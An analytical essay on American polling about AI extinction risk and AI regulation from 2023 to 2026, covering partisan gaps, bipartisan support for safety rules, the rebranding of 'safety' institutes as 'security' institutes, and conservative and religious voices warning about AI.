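YouGov has the clearest evidence that Americans are dividing by ideology over the risk of extinction from AI. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives was 44 percent.

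Conservatives had been slightly more worried than liberals and were now 17 points less worried. Nearly all of the change came from liberals becoming more worried. The same thing happened with global warming, and it doesn't fit the idea that Trump talked conservatives out of their fears.

The timing is also evidence against that explanation. YouGov's article was online by September 15, a day after Trump called the danger a hoax. Unless opinion moved by 17 points almost overnight, the gap existed before the September campaign.

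Surveys from the months before and after help to date it, although each asked a different question.

| Survey dates | Opinion | Left | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| February 18–March 1, 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| June 10–11, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% of Democrats | 52% of Republicans | 9 |
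| Published by September 15, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| September 15–16, 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% of Democrats | 73% of Republicans | 7 |
| September 18–21, 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The February figures come from YouGov, which asked about technology in general, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. They still show a party gap more than six months before the September attacks. That gap may not have existed a few months earlier. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. But that measure combined many different worries, and the study could have missed a small effect.

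The gap may have opened during the winter of 2025–26, when Sacks was already attacking doomers. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing polls by two pollsters who asked about different things.

The last row shows the widest gap, from a survey taken in the week after the attacks began. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported that 45 percent of independents thought the risks were very serious. The attacks could have pushed Republicans away from that answer. But the 29 percent leaves out Republicans who thought the risks were somewhat serious, and a differently worded question asked only a few days earlier had shown a gap of 7 points.

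A fair test would compare Republicans' answers to the same questions before and after the campaign. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) would be a good starting point. It put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and to a similar number in June and July, and it broke down the answers by party. The center could now ask those questions again.

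Liberals may have become more worried because they dislike Trump, and over those three years AI executives became his visible allies and he took up their cause. Other possible explanations are that liberals read more about AI or that different people now call themselves liberal. Conservatives' worry stayed flat, but it might have risen too if their leaders hadn't been telling them to relax.

### Rules that both parties like

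The second-to-last row is from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken in the days after Trump's remarks. It suggests his supporters hadn't yet followed him. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. While 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, only 28 percent thought Trump did.

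The best-known evidence of agreement between the parties predates the attacks by three months. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and found "negligible" differences between the parties.

| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% |
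| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls to keep AI from adversaries | 61% | 72% |

The institute favors stronger rules for advanced AI, and it wrote the questions. Three of its most striking results come from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. For example, 86 percent of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this one included no drawback or other reason to object.

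Most of the other questions were better, because they made people choose between two policies. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8. But the standards in that question would stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, while the alternative put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would pick that alternative, and most real opponents of regulation would not describe their position that way.

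The institute tried eight wordings, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent. The questions also covered different proposals, from testing by national-security officials to a review like the one for new drugs, so wording alone doesn't explain the range. But wording and proposal together mattered more than party, since support varied by 19 points across the questions, while the two parties differed by about 5 points on the off switch and on mandatory standards.

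Even the five-point gaps are uncertain because the sample included only about 339 Republicans. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance, or the real gaps could be about twice as large.

Pollsters with less at stake have found similar support. In a survey of 1,099 adults that ended on April 2, YouGov (2026) found that 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 percent wanted less. In late September, after the attacks, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If Republicans are about 30 percent of adults, more than half of them must have agreed for the total to reach 86 percent, even if everyone else agreed.

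Support for blocking state AI laws still depends on how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute's survey gave voters the option of letting states regulate AI until Congress does, and only 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating it. YouGov didn't offer that option, and 31 percent supported federal preemption of state AI laws.

### Divided on the fear, united on the rules

YouGov's 17-point gap and the AI Policy Institute's five-point gaps can both be right, partly because ideology isn't the same as party. Many Democrats and some Republicans call themselves moderates. YouGov found that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives are worried about AI ending humanity. Suppose 52 percent of moderates are too. Suppose also that half of Democrats are liberals, three-quarters of Republicans are conservatives, and the rest of each party are moderates. Then 56.5 percent of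 Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans would be worried, so the gap between parties would be 10.5 points, compared with 17 between liberals and conservatives.

People can also support a rule without sharing the fear behind it. A Republican who dismisses the risk of extinction may want an off switch because it seems inexpensive, or safety tests because she distrusts Silicon Valley. The AI Policy Institute's own survey is consistent with this, since the party gap was nine points on concern about AI and about five on the off switch. The survey included so few Republicans that the comparison is shaky, but the same people answered both questions over the same two days, so timing can't explain the smaller gap.

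The dates matter because the institute asked its questions in June, when voters had heard little from Trump about these rules. A party cue usually starts to change voters' views when the party's leader opposes a real bill. A pollster could test this by describing the same safety law to two groups of Republicans and telling only one that Trump opposes it.

Agreement seems to weaken when people hear about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized the September Politico poll on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. When Quinnipiac asked about a slowdown without mentioning a rival, 86 percent accepted it. The administration's most effective argument may therefore be the one about China rather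 than the one about shrimp.

There is little sign so far that the attacks have won people over. Forlini, citing the Politico poll, noted that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began. That poll started on September 13, the day before Trump's remarks to Huang, so it can't show a backlash against them. The October polls are better evidence that the campaign hadn't worked yet. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that worries about it crossed party lines. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

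Democrats haven't gained much from this. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) found that in mid-September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats with AI. In October, Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Voters increasingly differ in how much they fear AI, but they don't yet see AI safety as one party's cause.

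### "Safety" and "security"

Governments started avoiding the word "safety" well before September 2026. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

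Many conservatives had come to associate "safety" with censorship because they think social media companies' "trust and safety" teams, which remove posts, censored them. To them, an AI safety institute might sound like an office that decides what chatbots may say. The British announcement ruled out that role in almost those words. "Security" suggests foreign enemies and criminals, whom most conservatives want the government to fight.

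Replacing the word "safety" makes sense for an agency that needs to work with the Trump administration, but the case for doing so with ordinary voters is weaker. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, national-security testing was more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, but mandatory safety testing had more support than national-security testing in both parties. The proposals differed in other ways, and mentioning the government may have reduced support for national-security testing. Still, the word "safety" clearly did not alienate Republican voters in June, and most of them still put safety ahead of innovation in September.

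Renaming an institute can also change its work. A security institute has a more obvious reason to study terrorists who use AI than to study an uncontrollable AI system that nobody is misusing.

### Warnings from the right

After Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, some of Trump's most prominent supporters repeated the warning. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told his podcast audience, "We have to get ahead of this." The activist Charlie Kirk predicted that job losses would be a top issue in the 2028 campaign. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) described how the warning spread through pro-Trump media.

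Sixteen months later, Trump's allies would cast Amodei as the face of doom. His politics were already known in 2025, but conservatives could repeat his warning then because it was about American workers and nobody had yet told them it was the other side's position.

Religious leaders have their own reasons to worry about AI. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as another challenge to human dignity and labor. That month, two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump to urge caution about machines that people couldn't control. In October 2025, Moore and Steve Bannon signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building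 it. Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

None of these people needed longtermism to reach their views, which makes a figure like the pope hard to discredit with a memo about shrimp. They also want different things. Hinton might change his view if engineers learn to control superintelligence, but someone who objects to it because he believes only God should create minds won't.

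Conservatives can still be given the label. Humans First, a campaign for AI rules, is led by Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks has made the same accusation. It is fair to ask who started and paid for a campaign, and Humans First would do well to answer in detail. But the word "unwitting" makes the charge almost impossible to disprove, because it could apply to Kremer even if she rejected every idea in effective altruism.

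Humans First began as a coalition of left and right. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that the group split into two wings after its organizers decided the sides spoke different political languages and needed separate strategies. Each wing can now talk to its own voters about AI without first defending its allies' views on everything else. When Trump signed a weakened order on AI oversight, Kremer called it a victory and said it proved "you can promote American innovation without sacrificing American values". It's hard to imagine the same wording appealing to both her conservative audience and progressives.
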